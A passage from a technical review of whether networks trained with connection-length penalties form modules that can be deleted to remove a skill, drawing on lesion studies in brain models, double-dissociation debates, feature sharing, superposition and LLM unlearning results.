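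The penalty lowered success rates before anyone disabled a module. At the strength where modules first appeared, the rates fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two worlds with obstacles and by 0.8% in the two-key world. With a stronger penalty, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. The penalty itself was therefore weakening obstacle avoidance, a skill that a developer would want to keep.

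In the worlds with obstacles, the same modules appeared across training runs, whereas the clusters in modular addition varied. This is probably because each axis has its own input coordinates and output moves, so the wiring is fixed at both ends. That makes navigation an easy case, like the "independence" task. The modules shared information that both axes needed. In the two-key world, for example, both modules kept using the input that identifies the correct key, no matter how strong the penalty was.

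### The missing experiment

The table scores the studies that deleted or disabled something against the four tests. Only Shi and colleagues' networks had no length penalty.

| Study and task | Forget | Retain | Relearning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, modular addition | Fails: 15–34% left, against 1.7% by chance | Impossible with one skill | Not run | Not run |
| Liu and colleagues, two moons | Partial: some points misclassified | Impossible with one skill | Not run | Fails: deleting any weight does harm |
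| Nainani, digits | Not run: the circuit stays in | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Shi and colleagues, five calculations | Partial: the drop varies | Mostly passes | Not run | Not run |
| Soligo and colleagues, navigation | Partial: moves suppressed, not clearly forgotten | Unclear | Not run | Mostly passes: each module affects its own axis |

As far as preprints, public code and forum posts show, nobody has deleted a cluster from a length-penalized network and measured forgetting, retention and relearning together, though an unpublished thesis might contain such a test. KindXiaoming's public code for BIMT, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists six example notebooks that match the paper's experiments, and none covers removing or relearning a skill.

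Compute can't be the reason, since experiments of this size run on a laptop. A first experiment could train a BIMT network on two arithmetic tasks that share their inputs and outputs, so that the input and output wiring doesn't determine the result in advance. The experimenter would delete the cluster that matters most for one task and then run all four tests. Because the clusters change from run to run, the experimenter would need to repeat the procedure with many seeds. The results would also need to be compared with those from plain L1, since Shi and colleagues found task-specific weights in networks that had no length penalty.

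## Simulated lesions in brain models with wiring costs

Neuroscientists have run something close to the missing experiment. In the human visual cortex, one patch responds most strongly to faces, and others to objects or scenes. To find out whether such patches have to be innate, researchers train networks with a penalty on long connections and see whether patches form. Some then disable a patch, and measure which skill gets worse. They call this a lesion, which is the same operation as an ablation.

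### Early networks with short connections

Penalties on connection length are about thirty years older than BIMT. Jacobs and Jordan (1992) trained a small network on a "what" task and a "where" task, using a loss that penalized large weights more on longer connections. The network developed separate areas for the two tasks. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) point out in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex* that the output units for the two tasks were already in separate places. A length penalty draws hidden units towards the outputs they serve, so this layout probably helped separate the tasks.

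Bowers and Bullinaria (2005) found a similar dependence in simulations of evolution in which stem cells produced neurons and connections grew along chemical gradients. Bullinaria reports in *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* (2006) that modules appeared only when the simulation both limited how far connections could reach and placed the two tasks' outputs far enough apart.

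Bullinaria then showed that modules can evolve without any limit on distance. In a new simulation, the hidden units had no positions. Simulated evolution selected networks that learned quickly, and it varied how many of their 72 hidden units connected to the outputs of one task, the other, or both. When Bullinaria allowed only half of the possible connections, almost no shared units remained. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that plain L1 can separate calculations.

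### The Interactive Topographic Network

Blauch and colleagues applied a wiring cost to a network that classifies photographs, the Interactive Topographic Network. Its encoder, a standard 50-layer image network, turns a picture into a list of features. The encoder is followed by three layers that represent successive areas of inferotemporal cortex, which handles high-level vision, and then by 300 output units, one for each category.

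Only the three middle layers have a spatial layout. Each is a 32-by-32 grid with two units at every position. One is excitatory, so it can only raise the activity of the units it connects to, and the other is inhibitory and can only lower it. The wiring cost is

$$\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{1+w_{ij}^2},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two units and $D_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between them, on a grid with sides of length 1. Because the formula squares the distance, a connection ten times as long costs a hundred times as much. The fraction never reaches 1, so even a very strong connection costs less than $D_{ij}^2$.

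BIMT's penalty keeps growing with the weight and pulls small weights to zero. This penalty pulls only weakly on very small and very large weights, so a long connection can stay strong if the network's performance depends on it. This method also doesn't swap units.

Blauch and colleagues first trained the encoder on large collections of faces, objects and scenes. They then kept it fixed while they trained the three layers on a smaller set of 100 faces, 100 kinds of object and 100 kinds of scene, with 500 images of each. The trained network identified 86.4% of faces, 81.8% of objects and 65.9% of scenes in new images. It had developed a patch for each domain, although nothing in its design kept the outputs for the three domains apart, and in that respect it is a harder test than Jacobs and Jordan's.

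These patches became clear when Blauch and colleagues combined the wiring cost with a rule allowing only excitatory connections from one layer to the next. Networks with the cost but no restriction on the sign of connections developed only weak spatial organization. Under the rule, neighboring units receive positive signals from much the same sources, so they tend to respond alike. A normalization step makes units compete, which stops the whole layer from responding in the same way. BIMT does not restrict the sign of connections, so the two methods may produce different kinds of cluster.

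According to the curve Blauch and colleagues fitted, making the penalty ten times stronger divides the wiring cost by about 17 and lowers accuracy by only about 0.4% of its value. Training from different random starting weights still produced the patches, but in different places each time, as with BIMT's clusters.

### Deleting the face patch

Blauch and colleagues made their lesions in the last of the three layers, in four steps:

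1. They tested whether each unit responded more to one domain than to the other two.
2. They smoothed the resulting map and found the peak for each domain.
3. They set the activity of a circle of units around that peak to zero.
4. They measured accuracy on all three domains and compared it with the undamaged network's.

This is zero ablation of a spatial cluster, much like the proposed method for removing skills. The researchers tried several lesion sizes and focused on circles covering 20% of the layer, or about 205 grid positions.

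Each of these lesions did the most damage to the domain at its center and milder damage to the other two. Both effects were statistically significant for all three lesions (p < 0.05). The paper plots the sizes of the deficits but does not give them in the text. In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the work, Blauch describes the damage to the other domains as small by comparison.

Statistical significance alone is a poor measure of how much the side effects would matter to a developer, because with 10,000 validation images per domain, a drop of about one percentage point would probably be significant.

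The network does well on the control test, because the three lesions were the same size and each impaired a different domain most. Its result on the forget test is less certain. Blauch and colleagues call the deficit in the preferred domain especially severe, but accuracy could still be well above chance, which is one in 300.

The circular shape of the lesions may account for some of the side effects but not all of them. If the face patch had an irregular outline, a circle would take in some units from neighboring patches and miss some face units. To test whether shape explained the side effects, Blauch and colleagues made a second set of lesions, in which they disabled the 20% of units most selective for a domain, wherever those units were. The other domains still suffered smaller but significant deficits. Blauch and colleagues call the network's organization "highly specialized but not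 fully modular".

Their other measurements suggest why. Some units were selective for two domains. The similarity between two units' responses also declined smoothly with the distance between them, even within a single domain, so a patch has no clear boundary. Some units in the face patch helped to distinguish animate from inanimate objects, so deleting that patch would presumably make the network somewhat worse at recognizing animals.

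Weak long-distance connections are a less likely cause, because Blauch and colleagues found that the network lost very little accuracy when they kept only the strongest 1% of its connections.

A developer who made the lesion larger would remove more of the units that help to recognize faces, but also more units that the other domains use. A different wiring cost might improve this trade-off. Blauch and colleagues wanted to explain the brain, so they chose the penalty strength that produced the most brain-like map, judged by how response similarity fell off with distance, rather than the one that allowed the cleanest deletion. BIMT's stronger push towards zero weights might produce sharper borders, but nobody has compared the two methods.

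### Networks that reward similar neighbors

Newer brain models extend this work to language, but they don't penalize connection length. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a small language model with 784 units per layer, arranged on a 28-by-28 grid. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, made Topo-Omni by fine-tuning an existing model that handles images, sound and text. Both models use a smoothness loss:

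$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r_{ij},\, p_{ij})\big).$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the activity of units $i$ and $j$ over many inputs, and $p_{ij}$ measures how close together they are. The loss is lowest when the closest units respond most alike.

Both research teams use smoothness as a practical substitute for short wiring, since units that respond alike often work together. But the smoothness formula doesn't include connection weights, and smoothness can conflict with short wiring. Two units with the same inputs respond alike even if no connection joins them, while a unit that strongly inhibits another may respond in the opposite way despite their strong connection.

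TopoLM shows how much the two goals can differ. Rathi and colleagues gave units random grid positions in each layer, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. As a result, a unit's most important partners in the next layer may be anywhere on the grid. A cluster in TopoLM is a group of units in one layer that respond alike, and the rest of the circuit they belong to could be scattered.

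TopoLM developed clusters that preferred verbs or nouns. It scored 0.48 for clustering, against 0.11 for a model without the smoothness loss, on a scale where 0 means no spatial pattern and 1 means that neighbors are highly alike. The main text reports no lesion experiments. Rathi and colleagues note that the model's separate map for each layer limits how well it could simulate a physical disturbance of brain tissue, such as electrical stimulation.

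Topo-Omni places all its layers on one continuous sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the effect of suppressing a cluster on this sheet, choosing the 10% of units in the vision encoder that were most selective for faces. Suppressing these units reduced face identification to nearly zero and left the recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Suppressing units selective for those other categories only modestly affected face identification. This result is cleaner than the Interactive Topographic Network's in both forgetting and retention.

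However, AlKhamissi and colleagues altered the units' activity rather than deleting the units. They calculated the average activity for faces minus the average activity for everything else, and subtracted a multiple of this difference from the units' activity. This pushes the units away from a face-like response, much as Soligo and colleagues' value of −50 probably pushed their agent away from certain moves. Face identification could collapse because the units send misleading signals, even if the model could identify faces fairly well without them.

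Actually deleting units might also do more harm to other skills. In a separate test, 339 units responded more strongly to faces than to other things, but only by about 0.36 standard deviations. Units like these probably carry information about many kinds of image. Deleting them would remove all of that information, while subtracting the face-related difference leaves much of it in place.

The spatial arrangement may also not have made the skill any easier to separate. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that similar ablations work in models with no spatial layout. When they trained a version of Topo-Omni without the smoothness loss, its selective units matched human response patterns about as well. The original model probably already had face-selective units, and the smoothness loss grouped them.

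### Selective damage without separate modules

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades over what to infer from selective brain damage. If one patient can do task A but not task B, and another can do B but not A, the pattern is called a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have traditionally concluded from this pattern that A and B depend on separate modules.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), describes a well-known pair of patients with reading disorders, CAV and PW. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain has separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

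In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) argued that a double dissociation doesn't imply separate modules. His evidence came from a network that had learned to read 40 words. It turned letters into a pattern of 98 features of meaning, then turned that pattern into sounds. A group of "clean-up" units pulled rough patterns of meaning towards the exact pattern for a known word.

Damage at two places in this network produced opposite deficits. Cutting connections between the letters and the first hidden layer mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. Neither place was a module for one type of word, because the network used both parts for both types. It relied more on the clean-up units for concrete words, because these had more features of meaning, and more on the direct route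 from the letters for abstract words.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two parts contribute differently to the two types of word, so opposite deficits are no surprise, and people can decide whether to call the parts modules. This seems right, but whether the parts are modules for each type of word matters for removing a skill. Plaut's two parts were specialized for steps in reading, and each step served both types of word. Deleting the clean-up units to remove concrete words would also damage abstract words, and would leave the direct route for concrete words in place.

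Another reply is that some double dissociations occur only because a network is small. Bullinaria and Chater (1995) damaged networks in which every item shared the same hidden units. In small networks, losing a single unit could have large and arbitrary effects that sometimes looked like a double dissociation. In larger networks these effects disappeared, and the only pattern left was that items that followed a rule survived damage better than exceptions did. Bullinaria recommends using tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

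By that standard, knockouts in a BIMT network with six useful hidden units provide very little evidence about larger networks. This objection applies less to the Interactive Topographic Network, since each lesion disabled about 200 positions at once. But size does not rule out every misleading case. Bullinaria later obtained a strong double dissociation by damaging a whole network with no modules. Some of its items were frequent exceptions and others were rare but followed a rule, and the two kinds broke down at different rates.

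Comparing lesions of different sizes can also create a false double dissociation. Suppose two skills use the same units, but one declines steadily as units are removed while the other changes little at first and then drops sharply. Light damage would then mainly affect the first skill, and heavy damage would mainly affect the second. Blauch and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing lesions of equal size.

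Topographic maps, in which function changes gradually from place to place, are another alternative to modules that fits their network very well. Bullinaria cites a list by the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice that includes them among the systems that can produce double dissociations without having modules. Damage to opposite ends of such a map mainly harms different skills, even though no border divides the map.

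In *Double Dissociation*, Davies defends a weaker form of the traditional reasoning, in which a double dissociation supports separate modules when they are the best available explanation, even if others are possible. Nick Chater argues that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of the mind, so researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence.

Both positions lead to the same conclusion about the Interactive Topographic Network, because other evidence favors a map with overlapping regions. That evidence includes the side effects of the lesions, the units that respond to two domains and the gradual changes across the grid. A developer can look for the same kinds of evidence in any network and need not rely on lesions alone.

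### Recovery after a lesion

Blauch and colleagues measured accuracy immediately after each lesion and report no retraining, so their study also lacks a relearning test. The network would probably relearn faces quickly, for several reasons.

First, the lesion affected only the last of the three layers. Retraining could still use the face patches in the two earlier layers and the encoder, which had learned to recognize faces before the other layers existed.

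Face information also remained in the damaged layer itself. Before making any lesions, Blauch and colleagues grouped each unit with its nearest neighbors, 102 units in all, and tested whether the group's activity was enough to tell one face from another. Every group did this well above chance, including groups far from the face patch. The same was true of objects and scenes. The intact network may make little use of the face information outside the patch, but retraining could teach the output units to use it.

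According to Bullinaria, researchers have known since the 1980s that damaged networks can relearn rapidly from the information that remains. Those networks had no wiring cost, so we can't infer from them how fast a spatially trained network would recover.

Neuroscientists may see fast recovery as a strength in a model. Medical Xpress' *Neuroscientists use deep learning model to simulate brain topography* (2022) suggests that a general, flexible visual system might reorganize better after damage, as in children, who largely recover their sight after injuries that have lasting effects in adults. For someone trying to remove a skill, such recovery would mean the removal had failed.

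A relearning test on this network would be fairly easy to run, but the baseline would need both an encoder and three middle layers trained without faces. If only the middle layers were trained that way, the encoder would still supply features learned from faces.

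## Why skills share hidden units

Every lesion that Blauch and colleagues made in their vision network also harmed skills outside its target, so some units there were probably serving more than one skill. Three obstacles can get in the way of a clean deletion:

- Two skills may need the same feature, which is something the network works out on the way to its answer, such as the square of an input.
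- Unrelated features may be packed into the same units.
- One skill may be duplicated across several clusters.

A penalty on connection length could reduce the packing of several features into the same hidden units, at least in networks with spare units. But it mostly encourages skills to share a feature they both need, and it has a mixed effect on whether the network duplicates that feature.

### Three squares and three outputs

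Liu and colleagues used BIMT on a task whose outputs need some of the same features. The network receives three numbers and has to compute

$$y_1 = x_1^2, \qquad y_2 = x_1^2 + x_2^2, \qquad y_3 = x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2.$$

Only three units stayed active in the last hidden layer, and each carries one of the squares. The $x_1^2$ unit contributes to all three outputs, the $x_2^2$ unit to two of them and the $x_3^2$ unit to one.

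Liu and colleagues did not delete these units, but the effect of deleting one follows from the formulas. If the unit carried exactly one square, deleting it would add a mean squared error of 0.2 to any output that uses that square, because the average of $x^4$ is 1/5 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Unit set to zero | Error added to $y_1$ | Error added to $y_2$ | Error added to $y_3$ |
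|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_2^2$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $x_3^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Suppose a developer wants to remove $y_3$. Deleting the $x_3^2$ unit leaves the other two outputs intact, but the network still computes $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which can be used to estimate $y_3$. If the developer replaces the missing square with its average of 1/3, the error is only 0.089. A network without the skill that always output the average of $y_3$ would have an error of 0.267, so by this measure two-thirds of the skill survives.

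Removing $y_1$ is harder, because deleting the $x_1^2$ unit damages all three outputs. The developer could instead cut the weight that connects this unit to $y_1$. The first output then stops responding to the input, and the others don't change. But the feature is still in the network, so retraining that one weight restores the skill. In principle, one example with a nonzero $x_1$ is enough to work out its value.

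Fast relearning may not count against this cut, though. A network trained only on $y_2$ and $y_3$ also needs $x_1^2$, so it would probably learn $y_1$ about as quickly as the cut network relearns it. When a skill uses only features that other skills need, no deletion can slow relearning without damaging those skills.

Shi and colleagues rebuilt one skill from two others. They trained a network on five calculations, then extracted the weights that mattered for $a+b$ and those that mattered for multiplication. They passed the sum from the first part, along with the original $a$, to the second part, which gave $a(a+b)$ without any retraining. With a strong L1 penalty, the result was at least as accurate as the full network's answer to $a(a+b)$. Removing only the weights for $a(a+b)$ would therefore give little protection if the network could still add and multiply.

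### When separate copies cost less

The network could avoid sharing by computing $x_1^2$ several times, once near each output. Liu and colleagues don't say when this would lower the penalty, but the answer follows from their formula.

Suppose two outputs need the same feature. Let $C$ be the penalty on all the weights and biases that compute the feature, $w$ the weight from the feature's unit to each output, and $D$ the distance between the outputs as a fraction of the layer's width $A$. A shared unit can sit anywhere between the two outputs, and its two outgoing connections then cover a total sideways distance of $AD$. The penalty is

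$$C + 2|w|y_* + A|w|D.$$

Two copies, each directly in line with its own output, need no sideways connections but pay for the computation twice:

$$2C + 2|w|y_*.$$

Copies have the lower total penalty only if $A|w|D > C$. $\lambda$ multiplies both totals, so it cancels out. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore doesn't favor copies, but increasing the width $A$ does.

For real numbers, one can use the formula that Liu and colleagues recovered from the trained network:

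$$x^2 \approx 0.35\,\sigma\big[1.41\,\sigma(2.64x) + 1.99\,\sigma(-1.80x + 0.05)\big].$$

The absolute values of the weights and bias inside the brackets add up to 7.89. If every connection has the minimum length of 0.1, $C$ is about 0.79. The outgoing weight is 0.35 and $A$ is 2, so $A|w|D$ is at most 0.70, even for outputs at opposite edges of the layer. With three evenly spaced outputs, $A|w|D$ is 0.23 for neighbors and 0.47 for the outer two. Sharing adds a smaller penalty in every case, which agrees with what BIMT produced.

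This calculation assumes that the feature connects to both outputs with the same weight, and that its inputs are equally near both copies. The second assumption is false here because $x_1$ has only one position, which makes copies even less favorable. To build a distant copy, the network would need weights that add up to 4.44 to carry $x_1$ sideways, while carrying the finished square would take a weight of 0.35.

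A third assumption is that the weights have fixed sizes, and relaxing it changes the answer. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero. As *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) explains, multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by some factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. Training can therefore shrink the weights on long connections and enlarge those on short ones. For a feature with one incoming weight, let $m$ be the product of the incoming and outgoing weights. The lowest possible penalties are then

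$$2\sqrt{m\,y_*(2y_* + AD)} \ \text{ for sharing}, \qquad 4y_*\sqrt{m} \ \text{ for two copies},$$

and copies are cheaper once $AD > 2y_*$. At Liu and colleagues' settings, this happens when the outputs are more than a tenth of the layer's width apart. For a feature that takes two hidden layers to compute, as the square does, the same reasoning gives $AD > 6y_*$, or three-tenths of the width. But if the input has only one position, sharing is still cheaper at any distance. Liu and colleagues' network doesn't use ReLU, so it can't rescale its weights so freely.

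A length penalty generally favors sharing a feature when it takes a lot of computation and the outputs that need it are close together. It favors separate copies when the feature is simple, the outputs are far apart, and the inputs are available in both places. This is inconvenient for a developer who wants to remove one skill, because the features that take the most computation are the least likely to have separate copies.

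Separate copies would help with the retain test but might not make relearning harder. If the developer deletes the copy of $x_1^2$ near $y_1$, the copy near $y_2$ remains, and retraining can connect it to $y_1$ through one long weight, since whoever does the retraining has no reason to keep the length penalty.

### Sharing without a length penalty

L2 penalties (weight decay) also encourage sharing. In *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023) proved that if two ReLU units serve different outputs but have similar enough incoming weights, replacing them with one unit that serves both sets of outputs always lowers the total of prediction loss and penalty. After rescaling, a unit's penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Two units that each have one outgoing weight of 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one unit with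 both weights has a penalty of about 1.41.

They also trained networks with 150 hidden units and three outputs to imitate a random network with only five hidden units. With weight decay, five units stayed active, and all three outputs used them. With no penalty, 130 stayed active. With an L1 penalty, 85 stayed active, and there was little sharing between outputs.

The L1 result is a reason for caution about the calculation above. Under plain L1, where $A = 0$, one shared feature always has a lower penalty than two copies, but training still left many units unmerged. The L1 coefficient was only $10^{-9}$, the largest that let the network fit its data exactly, so the penalty may have been too weak to merge them. BIMT uses far larger coefficients, but it has no step that merges duplicate units, since swapping only changes their positions.

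Unrelated skills can share hidden units. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) studies networks trained with weight decay on several tasks at once, and its results don't depend on the tasks being similar.

Shared features also tend to develop sooner. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analyzed simplified networks in which switches open and close pathways and everything else is linear. With 10 kinds of input and 10 kinds of output, there are 100 tasks, one for each pair. A network can give each task its own pathway or send them all through the same hidden layer. Each task that uses a hidden layer adds to that layer's training signal, so in their equations a layer shared by all 100 tasks learns 100 times as fast as a layer used by one task. The shared pathway reduces the errors first and leaves little for the separate pathways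 to learn. This bias toward sharing was reliable once training covered about 40% of the pairs, and it faded when the starting weights were large.

If the same happens in BIMT, which starts with a weaker penalty, shared features could form before the penalty reaches full strength. To separate a shared feature later, the network would have to build a second copy, which wouldn't reduce the prediction loss because the first copy already works.

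### Related outputs become neighbors

BIMT can swap output units as well as hidden ones. In Liu and colleagues' classifier for handwritten digits, the outputs for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, and they suggest this is because the two digits look alike. The penalty probably favors this placement because two outputs that use the same feature need less sideways wiring when they are neighbors.

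Sharing features draws outputs together, which makes separate copies of those features less likely. If the ten outputs were in a single row, moving two of them from opposite ends to neighboring places would reduce $D$ from 0.9 to 0.1, and the benefit of a second copy, $A|w|D$, would fall to a ninth of what it was.

Developers usually want to separate closely related skills, such as those involving biological weapons and vaccines, but swapping could bring these skills together. The digit result is one observation from one trained network, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the network could still recognize 1 after 7 was deleted.

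The developer could turn off output swapping and place the unwanted skill's outputs far from the others. A similar layout probably helped Jacobs and Jordan's network separate its two tasks. But the developer would have to know before training which outputs belong to the unwanted skill, and not needing to know this is the main convenience of training without labels. The method also wouldn't work for a language model, which uses the same outputs for every subject.

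### Unrelated features in the same units

A network may need more features than it has units. It can then represent each feature as a pattern of activity across several units and let the patterns overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colors stored in two units:

$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

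To check for a color, the next layer can multiply the activity by that color's pattern and add up the results. The sum is 1 for the right color and −½ for either of the others, and a ReLU turns the −½ into zero. The colors interfere only when several are present together. If red and green both appear, each reads as ½ instead of 1.

Now suppose someone wants to remove green. Deleting the second unit leaves green and blue with the same value, −½, so they can no longer be distinguished. Deleting the first unit removes red and leaves green and blue distinguishable. Neither deletion removes green while keeping blue, even though the two colors are related only by being stored in the same units.

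Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, tested this kind of removal in networks that store 16 features in four hidden units. They placed a target feature and a partner in exactly opposite directions, then measured how well the network detected the target, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the shared direction lowered detection from 0.853 to 0.499 but more than doubled the error on the partner. Training the target's output to stay silent lowered detection almost as much, to 0.504, without harming the partner. However, resetting a single bias to its old value brought detection back to 0.820. Silencing the output in this way is much like cutting the weight from $x_1^2$ to $y_1$.

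The feature survived because the researchers had frozen the weights leading into the hidden units. When they let those weights change at the same rate as the others, resetting the bias no longer helped, although more flexible detectors could still find traces of the target.

Features that rarely occur together are the best candidates for packing, because they seldom interfere with each other. In a separate set of 1,200 runs, Samanta and colleagues let the networks learn the directions. The two features ended up nearly opposite in 5% of the runs that didn't restrict them from appearing together, and in 48% of the runs with the strongest restriction. By this logic, a language model might pack chemistry with poetry, since few texts need both.

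How much of this happens in large language models is unclear. Toy networks definitely use superposition, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it a hypothesis rather than an established fact for large language models. There is better evidence that overlap of some kind makes removal harder:

- *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) explains that a change aimed at one person or thing also disturbs others whose internal representations point in similar directions.
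- Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models in which biology overlapped with other subjects to different degrees. They then made each model worse at biology by the same amount. With two unlearning methods, the models with the least overlap suffered about a quarter as much damage to other subjects as the model with the most. With a third method, they suffered about three-quarters as much.
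- Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, who also found entangled skills in small networks trained on parity puzzles, tried to shrink a language model to its skill at Python code. After some retraining, removing random components worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python.

None of these results distinguishes packing from the sharing of useful features, and the retraining behind the last result could have masked differences between the two sets of components.

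Units can also respond to a mixture of features when the network has enough room to give each feature its own direction. For example, two features can have directions at right angles to each other that both run diagonally across the same two units. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish this from superposition, because such features can in principle be separated completely. Saha and colleagues found that the type of unit makes a big difference. In networks with tanh units, which level off at both ends, 30% of the units specialized in one of two tasks, and disabling the more specialized units didn't separate the tasks at all (a score of 0.00). With softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, 74% specialized, and the score was 0.59.

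A network's design can affect how much two tasks share hidden units, even when the tasks share an input. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026), one task used the first and second parts of the input, and another used the second and third. A ReLU network relied mostly on units that served both tasks, and pruning those that mattered for one task damaged the other in proportion. A network whose units multiply their inputs together developed separate units for each task, so much of the ReLU network's sharing was avoidable.

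A length penalty could help with both kinds of mixing, because it builds on L1, which penalizes mixed units. In the BIMT network for modular addition, circular patterns lined up with individual units, whereas earlier researchers had needed extra processing to find them. Liu and colleagues think the L1 part of the penalty probably explains this.

Distance is another reason not to pack unrelated features into one hidden unit. Suppose two features each have their own input and output, and one hidden unit carries the difference between them. It needs two incoming and two outgoing weights, the same number as two dedicated units, so packing does not reduce the penalty. If all four weights are 1 and the two features belong half a layer's width apart, the packed unit adds a sideways penalty of $2AD = 2.0$. With dedicated units, the total penalty for the four connections is 0.4. The arithmetic differs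 from the case of $x_1^2$ because the two features share no computation.

A penalty that pushes skills into separate units helps only if there are enough units and each feature can have its own location. If there are more features than units, the network can separate them all only by dropping some, which training on the prediction loss discourages. The penalty also does less to separate skills in a language model, where they share inputs and outputs.

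Sparsity may partly separate skills even without assigning distances between units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in language models with most weights exactly zero, the circuits needed for individual tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found understandable roles for up to 20–30% of the influential nonzero weights in such models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones. Smaller circuits have less room to overlap, but their size alone doesn't show that deleting one would leave other skills intact.

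### One skill in several places

Duplication affects the forget test because a skill can survive in the parts of the network that the developer doesn't remove. The clearest case is the modular addition network, where all three clusters contributed to every answer. Networks trained on that task from other random initializations also contained many copies of a smaller pattern, in which three units in one hidden layer connect to one unit in the next.

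The penalty discourages exact duplicates that serve the same output. If two identical units each supply half of what one used to, the total outgoing weight stays the same, but the penalty includes $C$ twice. Clusters like those in modular addition can survive because each improves the answer in its own way, and the gain in accuracy can outweigh the penalty for the extra wiring.

The condition $A|w|D > C$ applies to any two outputs, whether they belong to different skills or the same skill. A larger $A$ might therefore give two skills separate copies of a simple feature, as the developer wants, but it might also scatter copies within the skill the developer wants to delete.

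Disabling clusters one at a time can miss such copies, as it can miss backup components, so the developer would also have to test combinations. Ten clusters form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which is manageable in a small network, but the number of combinations grows quickly with more clusters.

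## Does separate structure give separate function?

Deleting a cluster of units removes a skill cleanly only if structural modularity comes with functional specialization, where each cluster serves only one skill. A connection-length penalty directly encourages modularity but not specialization. Several studies have tested how closely the two properties are linked in networks whose units have no positions.

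### Two halves joined by a few connections

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a recurrent network from two halves with 100 hidden units each. Within a half, every unit connects to every other. Between the halves there are 10,000 possible connections in each direction, and they allowed a fraction $p$ of these, from one connection to all 10,000. Training could move these connections to more useful places but couldn't add any.

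Each half of the network receives its own handwritten digit, and the network has to name one of the two. Which one depends on whether the digits have the same parity, meaning both are odd or both are even. The task is unusually well suited to a pair of specialized modules, because each half can identify its own digit and send the other half a single bit, odd or even.

With two equal halves, structural modularity by Newman's measure is

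$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which runs from 0 when all the connections exist to almost 0.5 when hardly any do. Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways:

- Retraining: they passed each half's output through a bottleneck of five units, froze everything before it, and retrained the last connections to name one of the digits.
- Weight masks: they searched for the 5% of weights that best identified one digit, and counted how many lay in the half that sees it.
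- Correlation: they kept one digit the same, varied the other, and checked how much a half's activity changed.

Each measure gives two values for each half, one for its own digit and one for the other half's digit. The specialization score is the difference between these values divided by their sum, so it is 1 for complete specialization and 0 for none.

All three scores rose with structural modularity, but only substantially once few connections remained between the halves. At $Q = 0.35$, or about 1,800 connections each way, a network can have little or no specialization. The weight-mask score didn't rise substantially until about $Q = 0.4$, or 1,100 connections. The other two stayed low until $Q$ passed 0.49, which leaves fewer than 100 connections out of 10,000. Even 100 connections can carry far more than one bit, and the training loss doesn't penalize their use, so details of each digit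 presumably spread to the other half.

It isn't clear how this applies to networks trained with BIMT. Liu and colleagues' digit classifier had an average modularity of only 0.238, but values from different networks aren't directly comparable because the measure's maximum depends on the number of groups. BIMT also penalizes long connections, whereas Béna and Goodman's network can use connections between its halves without penalty. Penalizing long connections could stop needless information from spreading, but it could also mean that the few left are ones the network can't do without.

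The five-unit bottleneck is there because, without it, a network with random, untrained hidden weights could identify the digits very well once its output connections were retrained. A skill that easy to learn would come back quickly after any deletion, so the relearning test needs a network that never learned the skill as its baseline.

### When specialization does appear

In a larger follow-up, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) used halves of 25 units each and replaced the weight masks with an ablation. They trained a set of output connections to name both digits from the activity of both halves, then silenced one half. A half is specialized if silencing it ruins performance on one digit and spares the other, so the ablation tests both forgetting and retention. Much as before, specialization was weak even above $Q = 0.4$ and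 rose sharply only near the maximum.

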